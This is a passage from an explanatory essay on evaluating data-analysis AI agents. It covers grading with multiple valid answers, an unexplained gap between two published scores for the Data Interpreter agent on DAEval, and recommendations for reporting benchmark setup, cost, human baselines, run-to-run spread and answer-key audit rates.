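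Suppose an analysis involves four such decisions, each with two defensible options, for 16 possible routes. If a competent analyst picks the same option as the key's author 70% of the time, the two will agree on all four decisions only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Grading against a single key would then fail about three in four competent analysts, and usually more in longer analyses, which tend to involve more decisions.

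DAEval deals with this by using constraints to settle the decisions in advance, which is fair as long as the constraints are clear. Text2Analysis instead accepts a set of answers. In the Titanic question, the grader could accept both 28.0 and 36.0. This costs little and needs no LLM judge, but it works only if the set includes every reasonable answer, and a long list makes it easier to pass with a bad method.

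DAComp's rubrics have separate criteria for each reasonable method. This suits requests that end in a report, where the reasons matter as much as the numbers, but it adds a source of error because the judge has to decide which method the agent used before checking the result.

For their biology tasks, Nie and colleagues had a second expert solve each one from the question and the data alone. They accepted a task only if the two answers matched, and revised or discarded the others. This is good evidence that specialists agree on the answer key, even in the spleen example. But the check favours questions with one obvious method, and the team acknowledges that DSGym leaves out work with several valid interpretations.

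Sets of accepted answers are probably the best choice for numerical questions with two or three sensible readings, and rubrics for open requests. A tolerance for small differences helps only with rounding. A tolerance wide enough to cover both 28.0 and 36.0 would also pass many wrong answers.

### Data Interpreter's two scores on DAEval

A score can also depend on who runs the test. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Data Interpreter*, describe an agent that breaks a request into a graph of dependent tasks and revises the graph when a task fails. They report that it scored 94.93% on DAEval with GPT-4o. You, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Data Interpreter with GPT-4o themselves and got 75.78%, which they list beside the original figure in *DatawiseAgent*.

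Five scaffolds were tested with GPT-4o, and each was scored in more than one way. The stricter measure requires every value in an answer to be right. The other gives partial credit, so an answer with two of its three values right earns 0.67.

| Scaffold with GPT-4o | Every value right | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 73.54% | 76.43% |
| Data Interpreter | 75.78% | 79.97% |
| ReAct | 81.32% | 87.48% |
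| TaskWeaver | 85.99% | 89.35% |
| DatawiseAgent | 85.99% | 89.95% |
| Data Interpreter, as Hong and colleagues reported it | 94.93% | not given |

Both teams used GPT-4o with the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, set to 0, so those settings don't explain the 19-point gap. Hong and colleagues describe their measure simply as accuracy, so they may have given partial credit, but that would explain only about four of the 19 points.

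How the graders collected the answers could matter more. DAEval's grader requires a strict answer format, and using a second model to reformat answers raised GPT-4's score by about six points in the original tests. Data Interpreter produces a series of code steps and results, so someone has to decide how to turn its last output into a DAEval answer.

The two teams may also have counted different questions. No whole number of correct answers out of 257 gives exactly 94.93%, or the 75.92% that Hong and colleagues report for GPT-4o without their agent. Hong and colleagues' scores could be averages over several runs, or they could exclude questions for which the agent returned nothing usable. An agent that answered 205 questions and got 195 right would score 95% on the questions it answered and 76% on all 257, almost exactly the gap between the two reports. Neither paper confirms this explanation.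 You and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in setup or to factors that the original paper didn't fully specify.

Data Interpreter's 94.93% with GPT-4o also looks surprising beside Hong and colleagues' other results. With GPT-4, it scored only 73.55%, below the 78.99% that GPT-4 scored in DAEval's own scaffold. They explain that Data Interpreter's long working notes overflowed GPT-4's context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once, and that GPT-4o's longer window solved the problem. This is plausible, but it would mean that changing the model added 21 points. The best of the later models that Nie and colleagues tested reached 92.82%, on a version of DAEval without the faulty questions.

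The lower score, 75.78%, is also open to some doubt, because You et al. were promoting a rival agent, and researchers usually know how to get the best out of their own system but not somebody else's. It is still the better figure for comparing Data Interpreter with the other scaffolds in the table, because one team scored them all in the same way. On that evidence, Data Interpreter did no better than a simple ReAct loop, whereas the original report lists a 25% improvement over GPT-4o alone.

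### What a benchmark's makers should report

Readers could have settled the Data Interpreter question if both papers had described the scaffold and the scoring in full. A useful description gives the software version, the exact model, the prompt, the limits on steps and time, how the grader extracts answers, and the score for a question with no answer. You et al. publish some of this for their own agent, which is limited to seven rounds of planning, six steps on each part of a task, and eight attempts to fix an error.

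Benchmark results should include cost as well as score. On DSBench's 74 modelling tasks, DatawiseAgent with GPT-4o covered 53.18% of the distance between a simple baseline and the best known result, for $18.49 in total. With GPT-4o mini, it covered 46.61% for $2.13 but took about 292 seconds per task, compared with 124 for GPT-4o. The better choice therefore depends on whether the user is short of money or time.

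A human baseline should use the same tasks and the same grader as the agents. DSBench's human score is 65.02 and DatawiseAgent's score is 53.18, but the human score comes from only 22 of the 74 competitions. If those 22 were easier than the rest, the real gap is smaller. Running human answers through the grader also helps find bad keys, because if several experts give the same "wrong" answer, the key is probably wrong.

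Benchmark makers should also run each agent several times and publish the spread along with the average. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but doesn't remove it, and in a long analysis one different early step can change everything after it. Artificial Analysis sets a good example by running every question five times.

Few benchmarks publish an audit rate, the share of a random sample of questions in which independent experts find a fault. Audits should count wrong keys separately from ambiguous questions, because only a wrong key is certain to penalise a correct agent. Experts who checked 100 Text2Analysis items judged 12% of the results to be wrong, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be about 7% to 20%. If two agents are three points apart on a benchmark with that many wrong keys, correcting the keys could reverse their order.
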